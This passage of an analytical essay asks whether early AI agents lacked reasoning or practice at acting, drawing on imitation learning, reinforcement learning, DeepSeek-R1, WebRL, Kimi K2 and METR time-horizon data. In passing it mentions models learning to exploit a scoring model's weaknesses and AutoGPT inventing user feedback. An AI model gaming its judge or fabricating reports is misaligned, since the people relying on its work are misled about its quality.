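A single run with a 2025 model would not settle whether reasoning was what the 2023 agents lacked, because that model differs from GPT-4 in many other ways. A better experiment would test the original GPT-4, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a hybrid model with its thinking on and then off, each in both AutoGPT and a plain loop. GAIA would be a natural test because AutoGPT's 2023 scores are available for comparison, but some of its answers have been public for years. Giving all the models new questions of the same kind would avoid that problem. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did well in AutoGPT, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the agents of 2023 needed reasoning models to work well.

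## Training models to act

An agent needs to know what to do when a command fails. GPT-4 learned from text that rarely shows this, because the internet has many finished programs but far fewer records of someone typing a command, reading an unexpected error and trying something else. The agents of 2023 may have failed mainly because their models had so little practice at acting. METR found that OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30% in an unchanged scaffold, which shows how much later training can matter. If agents mainly lacked practice, they needed a kind of training that happened to arrive around the same time as reasoning models.

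### Why imitators drift

A model that learns by copying good work gets few examples of the situations its own mistakes will create. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, long before language models could act. In one test, a program learned to steer a car in a racing game by copying a human player. A good player mostly stays on the road, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back onto it. After one bad turn, the program is in a situation that its training barely covered, and it is likely to make another mistake.

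Suppose the program picks a wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations the expert encountered, and the task has *T* steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the program would make *Tε* mistakes on average. Ross and colleagues explain that it can make as many as *T*²*ε*. They also cite an example in which each output depends on the previous one, so after a mistake the outputs stay wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the program would average 0.5 mistakes per run if mistakes didn't affect later steps, and 9.4 in the example. The worst-case limit is 25.

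The compounding formula *p*ⁿ gives every step the same chance of error, but an imitator's chance of error rises after its first mistake. The results include getting stuck in a corner and repeating one action over and over, according to CS288's *Agents Reasoning* (2026), a set of university course slides. GPT-4 repeated one action in this way in 12 of the 31 failed runs that METR read.

To fix this, Ross and colleagues let the program drive, recorded the situations it got into, had the expert supply the right action for each, and trained it again on the enlarged set. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to *T*, as long as the expert could recover from the program's errors within a few steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without extra assumptions no method can avoid the faster growth, even one that consults the expert along the way, because the expert's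 advice doesn't help after a mistake that can't be undone.

Having an expert correct every step of an agent's work would be very expensive. Reinforcement learning needs only a score at the end.

### Learning from attempts

The version of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1 works as follows:

1. Attempt: the model tries the same task several times. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
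2. Score: a program checks each result, for example by running a project's tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Compare: each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are).
4. Reinforce: training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

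DeepSeek also limited how much a single update could change the model, and penalised the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. An attempt at a maths problem is one long answer, while an agent's attempt is a whole trajectory, including every command the model wrote.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program and two pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If one of the successful attempts included a failed command and a way around it, training makes that recovery more likely too. The model learns the recovery without a demonstration, by practicing it in the kind of situation its own mistakes produce.

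If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The starting model must therefore already succeed sometimes, which is a serious obstacle on long tasks. The next table applies the compounding formula to a task of 50 steps.

| Chance that a step succeeds | Chance of completing the task | Chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure |
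|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 95% | 8% | 47% |
| 99% | 61% | 98% |

An agent that gets 80% of steps right would need about 70,000 attempts to complete a 50-step task once, if every step has to be right. So a company with thousands of long practice tasks in 2023 might still have had a model too unreliable to learn from them. Anything that made steps more reliable would have helped start this training, including a larger model, a better format for tool calls, or reasoning. Reasoning could therefore have contributed indirectly, even if most of the improvement in agents came from practice. But a company could also have started with shorter tasks.

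A single score for the whole run is a crude signal. If an agent does nine steps correctly and ruins the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. Good steps appear more often in runs that pass, so training should still favor them overall, but only after many attempts.

### R1 could reason but not operate tools

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a model that reasoned very well but was poor at agentic tasks. DeepSeek compared it with V3, its non-reasoning model built on the same base. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with V3's 39.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2%, only 7.2 percentage points above V3's 42.0%.

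DeepSeek attributed the small gain to a lack of training. Checking a software repair takes much longer than checking a maths answer, which slows reinforcement learning, so the company had not applied it to software on a large scale. R1 was also worse than V3 at function calling and multi-turn conversations. DeepSeek expected to fix R1's problems with tool use in the next version, since an environment for practicing it is not hard to build.

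DeepSeek got the 49.2% with Agentless, whereas R1 fixed only 2% when it had to choose its own commands in SWE-agent. R1 could evidently work out how to repair about half of the issues but could not operate the software needed to make the repairs.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports scores at each stage of training. Aider Polyglot, in the last column, tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Aider Polyglot |
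|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 77.9% | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| Dev1 | Fresh start from thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| Dev3 | Examples that included code engineering and ordinary writing | 78.1% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 49.2% | 53.3% |

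R1-Zero and the finished R1 were almost equally good at competition mathematics, but R1 scored more than four times as high on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark. The largest gain, 19 points, came when DeepSeek added the examples of code engineering and ordinary writing. Part of the benchmark's difficulty is writing edits in a format that software can apply, which a model doesn't practice by solving equations.

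### Small models that learned to use websites

By contrast, some models learned to act without learning to reason at length. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train small open models to carry out tasks on five websites. The model chose each action based on the current page's code and a list of its earlier actions. It got a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Most tasks came with no way to check the result, so the researchers trained a second language model to judge whether the agent had succeeded, based on the instruction, the actions and the final page.

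They also had too few tasks, so after each round of training they generated new ones from those the agent had just failed. They found that when the model learned again from old runs, those of moderate difficulty worked best. We would expect something similar from the formula for the advantage, because when a model always passes or always fails a task, there are no better or worse attempts to compare.

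| Model | Tasks completed on WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 42.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, before training | 6.1% |
| GLM-4-9B, after training | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training | 49.1% |
| AutoWebGLM, trained by imitation | 18.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.9% |

For the 70B model, the conference version by Qi et al. reports 47.3% instead of 49.1%. Either way, the model completed about half of the tasks, and even the 8B model did more than twice as well as GPT-4 Turbo. The method did not train the models to produce a long chain of thought. AutoWebGLM's much lower score fits the theory that models trained by imitation drift, though it also used a different underlying model.

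The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo favors the small models, because they had been trained on the five websites and GPT-4 Turbo presumably had not. The experiment shows that training can make a weak model a fairly good agent on websites it was trained on, but not how well that model would do on a new one.

### Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1

In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. The website for the company's Kimi models listed it among the "non-thinking models" and described it as optimised for agentic tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives an unusually open account of how the company optimised the model for these tasks.

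Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and used language models to generate over 20,000 more, in areas from financial trading to robot control. It created thousands of agents with different sets of tools and wrote tasks for them with explicit success criteria. Language models simulated the users, and a separate simulator stood in for the tools. This simulator tracked the agent's changes and sometimes returned partial failures. A judge model discarded every run that did not meet the criteria, and Moonshot trained K2 to imitate the rest. These successful runs could include recoveries from tool failures, which helps with the weakness that Ross and colleagues had identified.

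Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. For software, it turned GitHub issues into practice tasks with automated tests. It ran these on a system that could keep more than 10,000 isolated computers going at once. Moonshot also trained a judge model to detect factual claims that nothing in the context supported, which would include errors like AutoGPT's made-up user feedback.

Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K2 Instruct*, gives scores on SWE-bench Verified both with Agentless and with a scaffold that lets the model act. All the models ran without long thinking.

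| Model | Agentless | As an agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | +22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | +19.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B scored nearly the same when a fixed program made the decisions, but 20 points apart when they made their own. Neither model was using long thinking, so that can't explain the gap. Reasoning training can't easily explain it either, because Qwen3-235B, a hybrid that Alibaba had trained to reason, was the only model that did worse when it could act. Practice at acting is the most likely explanation, though OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-4.1's training to confirm it. The exact differences are less reliable than the overall pattern because the agent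 scores don't all come from one scaffold. The two Claude figures, for instance, match those Anthropic had published.

Thinking added little to K2's score on this test. Moonshot's September update of K2 fixed 69.2% of the issues without long thinking. The reasoning version, released in November, fixed 71.3%, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. The two versions also differ in other ways, but a two-point gain is close to what one would expect from Anthropic's tests of extended thinking on software.

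*Kimi-Dev* (2025) is evidence that a model that already has coding skills can learn to act by imitation. Its developers first trained a 72-billion-parameter model on the separate parts of a repair, in the manner of Agentless. They then trained it to imitate publicly available SWE-agent trajectories, with no reinforcement learning on whole runs. It fixed 48.6% of the benchmark's issues, almost the same as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent-LM, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same trajectories, fixed 40.2%. Software issues may suit imitation because an agent can usually undo a bad edit.

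### OpenAI combined the two

OpenAI used both kinds of training for its agent products of early 2025. The company described Operator's model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. It trained deep research on real tasks that required a browser and Python, using the reinforcement learning methods developed for o1. It also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools.

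OpenAI did not release versions of these models with only one of the two ingredients, so it is unclear from the products which mattered more. The improvement since o1-preview, which planned well but used tools badly, suggests that practice with tools helped. Deep research came from the same line of models after OpenAI had added that practice, and customers could use it for real reports. But o3, the model behind deep research, was also much better at reasoning than o1-preview, which must account for some of the improvement.

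### Yao's case for reasoning

Shunyu Yao, who worked at OpenAI when he published *The Second Half* in April 2025, thinks practice alone had already been tried and had not been enough. By his account, OpenAI's original plan was to turn the digital world into a set of games and solve them with reinforcement learning. Its Universe and World of Bits projects turned websites and computer programs into such games. The company made great progress on individual problems such as the video game Dota, but it never came close to building an agent that could use a computer, and what its agents learned in one area did not transfer to another.

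*The Second Half* attributes the change to pre-training on language and to reasoning, which lets a model use what it learned in pre-training. Yao admits that adding thoughts to an agent's possible actions looks like a terrible idea in the classical theory. Suppose one of two boxes contains a million dollars. Picking at random is worth $500,000 on average, but nothing if infinitely many empty boxes are added. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, since they are endless in number and none of them changes the world. Yao answers that a model trained on language has learned from so much human thinking that it tends to have useful thoughts, which help it choose the right box instead of picking at random.

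This explains well why practice failed in OpenAI's early projects and worked later, but it is a weaker argument that agents needed reasoning models. Those early agents had no language pre-training, so their failure shows little about what GPT-4 would have learned from practice. The reasoning in Yao's example is also the short kind that ReAct produced with a prompt in 2022.

K2 is the best available test of whether practice carries over to new tasks without long reasoning. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has issues from projects in several programming languages, it fixed 47.3%, against 31.5% for GPT-4.1 and 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. It had practiced on many GitHub issues, so these tasks were fairly close to its training. Its practice with 20,000 invented tools suggests that a model can also become more general by practicing on so many things that few new ones are completely unfamiliar. Moonshot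 needed a huge amount of simulated work for this, and a model that could reason through an unfamiliar tool might need less.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps a model learn to act. Yin and colleagues found that a small model gained more reward from practice with tools when it had to think. If this also holds for large models, a company that already had a reasoning model would build a capable agent sooner.

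### One method with two results

Yao credits reasoning models and agents to a single recipe, so neither may have caused the other. Willison (2025) quotes a similar account by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, who calls reinforcement learning from automatically checkable results the major new stage of training in 2025. Models trained this way on maths and code puzzles developed strategies that look like reasoning to people. On this account, the same method should produce skill at acting when models are trained on tasks that require action.

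If so, a model should be good at the kinds of tasks it was trained on. R1 was trained mostly on problems with one answer, and it learned to reason but could not handle tools. The small models in *WebRL* were trained on websites and became web agents. These results fit a common cause better than the idea that agents needed reasoning first. If agents had needed reasoning first, R1 should have been a far better agent than an 8B model trained on websites.

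Reasoning models may also have come first because mathematics was an easier place to start this kind of training. According to DeepSeek, the training needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. Mathematics meets these needs most easily because a program can check an answer in a fraction of a second. To check a software repair, the company has to set up the project and run its tests. Web tasks need working websites and some way of judging what the agent did. A company with a new training method would naturally try it on mathematics before actions, even if training on actions did not depend on training on mathematics. DeepSeek followed this order for this reason. *WebAgent-R1*, which trains agents on whole web tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, likewise describes earlier reinforcement learning for language models as mostly limited to single-turn problems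 such as mathematics.

GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, completed 17.6% of WebArena-Lite's tasks without special training, while Llama-3.1-8B had started its training at 4.8%. So by late 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview, OpenAI had a model that succeeded often enough to learn from web tasks of about ten steps. OpenAI may have lacked the tasks, the checks and the computers to run them on. Nobody outside the company knows whether it tried to train a model this way.

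Even if the same training produced both reasoning and capable agents, the reasoning could also have made the agents better or quicker to train. *WebRL*'s agents were good only by the standards of 2024, and no one has shown that practice without trained reasoning would have led to an agent as capable as deep research.

### Agents that learned from reasoning models

A model that isn't a reasoning model can still benefit from one by training on its output. Moonshot used several of its own models, including K1.5, a reasoning model it had released in January 2025, to write candidate answers for K2's training examples. K2's reinforcement learning also included mathematics and logic puzzles. K2 therefore shows that an agent can work without thinking at length, but not that a company could have built K2 if reasoning models hadn't existed.

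Training a model on a reasoning model's output can improve it a lot. DeepSeek trained small models on R1's output, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, better than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. K2 may have gained less, because it learned to answer without the long chains of thought that these small models learned to write. A version of K2 trained without K1.5's answers would show how much they helped, but Moonshot has not published one.

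A model can also pick up reasoning from another model's outputs by accident. DeepSeek collected its base model's training text from the web and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, then noticed that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Any model trained on web text from 2025 may have picked up some reasoning this way, including GPT-4.1, whose developer had reasoning models of its own.

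The agents in *WebRL* are stronger evidence that agents didn't need reasoning models, because they were built on GLM-4-9B and Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in June and July 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also appeared too soon after o1-preview for Anthropic to have made much use of that model's output, although Anthropic could have had an unreleased reasoning model. The case that agents could do without reasoning models altogether therefore rests on the *WebRL* agents, which were trained on only five websites, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training is mostly secret.

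### Work that a program can check

If agents became capable through training on scored attempts, they should be best at work that is easy to score. DeepSeek predicted roughly this. It expected the method to succeed at any task that a program can evaluate reliably, and to struggle at tasks such as writing, where another model has to provide the score and the model being trained can learn to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses.

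The results so far mostly fit. In 2025, software agents did well on SWE-bench Verified, but the best agent failed almost all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Scores on the index have since risen a lot, but this kind of work is still difficult to score automatically. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so at least about two-thirds of the projects it accepted were unacceptable. A company that used such a judge for training would mostly reward its agent for work that clients would reject.

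Companies are trying to get around this by creating artificial practice material for their models. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the technical reports on five leading Chinese models, including K2, all describe synthetic data as central to their agents' reinforcement learning. The companies have not released the data or explained in detail how they make it, so outsiders can't tell which parts matter most.

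The two kinds of work differ in more than ease of checking. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require operating design software through a screen, which would be hard for a language model even if its results could be checked perfectly. The pattern supports reinforcement learning as the main cause of progress, but it doesn't show how much came from practice at acting and how much from practice at reasoning, because companies trained models in both on results that a program could check.

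## Whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived

If a lack of reasoning had been holding agents back, their measured ability should have risen faster once reasoning models arrived. Progress did speed up sometime in 2024. But the timing fits OpenAI's models much better than Anthropic's, whose agents nearly tripled the length of task they could handle before Anthropic released a reasoning model.

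### How METR estimates a time horizon

The longest record of agents' ability is METR's series of time horizons, which are based mostly on how long skilled people took to complete its tasks. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

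Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's results:

*P*(success) = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the part in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

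Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.86. For a 12-minute task, 0.86 × ln(60/12) is 1.38, which gives an 80% chance of success. For a four-hour task, 0.86 × ln(60/240) is −1.19, and the chance is 23%.

The estimate's reliability depends on the tasks with lengths near the horizon, and there were few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's original set had just 14 tasks.

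### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2026 METR published new estimates after increasing its number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, including two versions of GPT-4. It did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold. METR also ran o1-preview on the new tasks, but its announcement lists no revised figure for o1-preview, o1 or either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

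The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Where METR's announcement has no original figure, the number comes from Epoch AI, which republished METR's data.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | No | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
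| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 6.4 (2.9–12.9) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 18.7 (9.5–34.4) | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22.2 (11.6–40.8) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | No | 29.6 (14.0–59.1) | – |
| GPT-4o, November version | November 2024 | No | 9.2 (4.2–18.0) | 5 (3–10) |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39.2 (17.6–84.4) | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 18.5 (9.0–33.8) | – |
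| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 26.9 (13.5–51.0) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Yes | 173 (81–411) | – |
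| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

(GPT-4o's revised figure comes from a separate check METR made of its new testing software.)

The revised figures for 2025 are probably a little high. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. At the pace of 2025, a 20% cut is equivalent to about five weeks of progress.

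The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly behind o1-preview, the October version was ahead of it, and o1 was ahead of both Claude versions. These gaps are small compared with the confidence intervals. METR had also adapted its scaffold for the two o1 models but not for Claude. So the series is not good evidence that the first reasoning models were better agents than the best non-reasoning model of the time.

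Among OpenAI's models alone, however, progress appears to have sped up when reasoning arrived. The horizon less than doubled in the 20 months from the first GPT-4 to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. One month later, o1 had a horizon more than four times as long as GPT-4o's.

The horizon of Anthropic's models rose from 6.4 minutes with Claude 3 Opus to 18.7 minutes with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in under four months and without a reasoning model. By the autumn of 2024, Anthropic's best non-reasoning model had about three times the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a larger difference than the one between GPT-4o and o1-preview. Whatever Anthropic changed helped agents at least as much as OpenAI's first attempt at trained reasoning did.

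DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a closer comparison because the company built them on the same base model. R1's horizon was 1.46 times V3's, which equals a little under four months of progress at the long-run rate. The gain was modest for a model that doubled V3's score on competition mathematics, though R1 had little training in using tools.

### How fast the horizon doubled

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days. The model o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006).

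These results suggest an acceleration, but Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the recent trend because it rested on seven leading models from 2024 and 2025. A single model above the line is also compatible with a one-off jump as well as a lasting change of pace. METR's January 2026 announcement had more models to work with:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
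|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The revised figure for all models uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

The interval around the revised figure of 131 days runs from 107 to 161, and even 161 days is faster than the long-run rate. But part of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

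In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. By these estimates, most of the speed-up came after o1.

By late 2026 the revised tasks were also too easy for the leading models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a set that included much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Rapid progress therefore continued after the first year of reasoning models,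 but this doesn't show whether the pace had changed.

### When the faster pace began

Epoch AI tried to date the change by fitting two connected straight lines to the top scores on its capabilities index from December 2021 to December 2025. The index combines scores on many benchmarks, most of which do not test agents. The lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval for the break of March 2023 to August 2024. The same kind of analysis dated a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024.

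The April date doesn't rule out o1-preview, even though the model came out five months later and a few weeks after the end of the interval. The fit uses two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. If the best score jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster than before, the steeper line, extended backward, would cross the older one some time before September, and the fit would put the break there.

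By a rough calculation, this could account for the date. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, an extra jump of about three points in September would move the crossing back to April. The best score rose from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June to 136.4 for o1-mini in September. The older pace would have added about two points, so the extra jump was about four. Epoch AI's break is therefore compatible with an acceleration that began with the o1 models.

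Epoch AI's later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve, including some that allowed for jumps, to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. For the capabilities index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. On those lines, reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each individual measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and those curves have no specific date when progress sped up.

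The comparison between the two lines is also somewhat unfair to non-reasoning models. From early 2025, leading companies put most of their effort into reasoning models, so they no longer built the best non-reasoning models they could. The last entry in Epoch AI's list of non-reasoning record-holders is GPT-4.5 from February 2025, with 137.6 points. Kimi K2 scored 140.6 that July but isn't on the list.

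The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found a steady doubling time of 4.8 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, but individual results varied around that trend. The time horizon rose from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 6.2 hours for o1-preview in September, and their intervals do not overlap. The next model listed, seven months later, reached only 8.4 hours.

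On METR's tasks, the same two models performed almost equally well. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no external tools, so it depends more on thinking through a problem than on operating software. The contrast fits o1-preview's trouble using tools in other tests.

METR's figures are not precise enough to date the acceleration. In the revised series, the horizon was almost flat between the two versions of GPT-4 in 2023. It then doubled about every 117 days from November 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and about every 113 days from then until Claude Opus 4.5. The acceleration therefore came before February 2025, but both Claude 3.5 Sonnets and both o1 models were released in the fifteen months before then. The original series has figures for all four, and its fastest growth began after October 2024. Moving a few models within their confidence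 intervals would shift that start by months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that even the intervals for GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, though Sonnet was obviously more capable.

METR's confidence intervals make this problem look slightly worse than it is. A set of tasks that happens to be hard lowers every model's horizon, so the errors tend to be correlated, and Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. The evidence is still consistent with a speedup that started anytime from early 2024 to the beginning of 2025.

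### Reasoning, reinforcement learning or spending

Increased training computation is the weakest of the three explanations. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only about 30% more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-4, yet its original horizon was three and a half times as long. It also estimates that Grok 4's training used more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5's, yet Grok 4 had the shorter horizon. These estimates are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong for total computation to explain the differences.

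*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, makes a similar argument. Training computation had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as the horizon. In 2024 and 2025 the horizon grew about tenfold a year, but growth in computation did not speed up to match. The essay suggests that companies were instead expanding reinforcement learning, which could grow very quickly because it had started as a tiny share of the total. It predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share.

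Higher spending on running the models is harder to rule out as an explanation for any speed-up. Reasoning models use far more computation per answer, and Epoch AI says that this increase, heavier reinforcement learning and long chains of thought all arrived within a few months of each other. Because of that timing, a trend line can't separate their effects.

Reinforcement learning in general fits the dates better than trained reasoning does. It could account for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as o1 and o3, if Anthropic used it to train Claude on software tasks, which the company has not confirmed. WeirdML also fits this explanation, because its format is unlike what companies had been training models to do. But adding more reinforcement learning did not produce enormous gains. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that it might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The original estimate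 for GPT-5, released that month, was 2.3 hours.

Reasoning could still explain much of the speedup. OpenAI's agents improved abruptly with o1, and the fastest stretch of METR's original series includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, both trained to reason. Their developers had also trained them to use tools, so we can't tell from the series how much each kind of training contributed.

### Work without a clear score

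This evidence all comes from tasks that suit reinforcement learning. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

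Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine other benchmarks and found similar exponential growth, although in some fields agents could still replace people only for seconds or minutes at a time.

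The original study scored even its messier tasks automatically, but METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that people had to judge. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.
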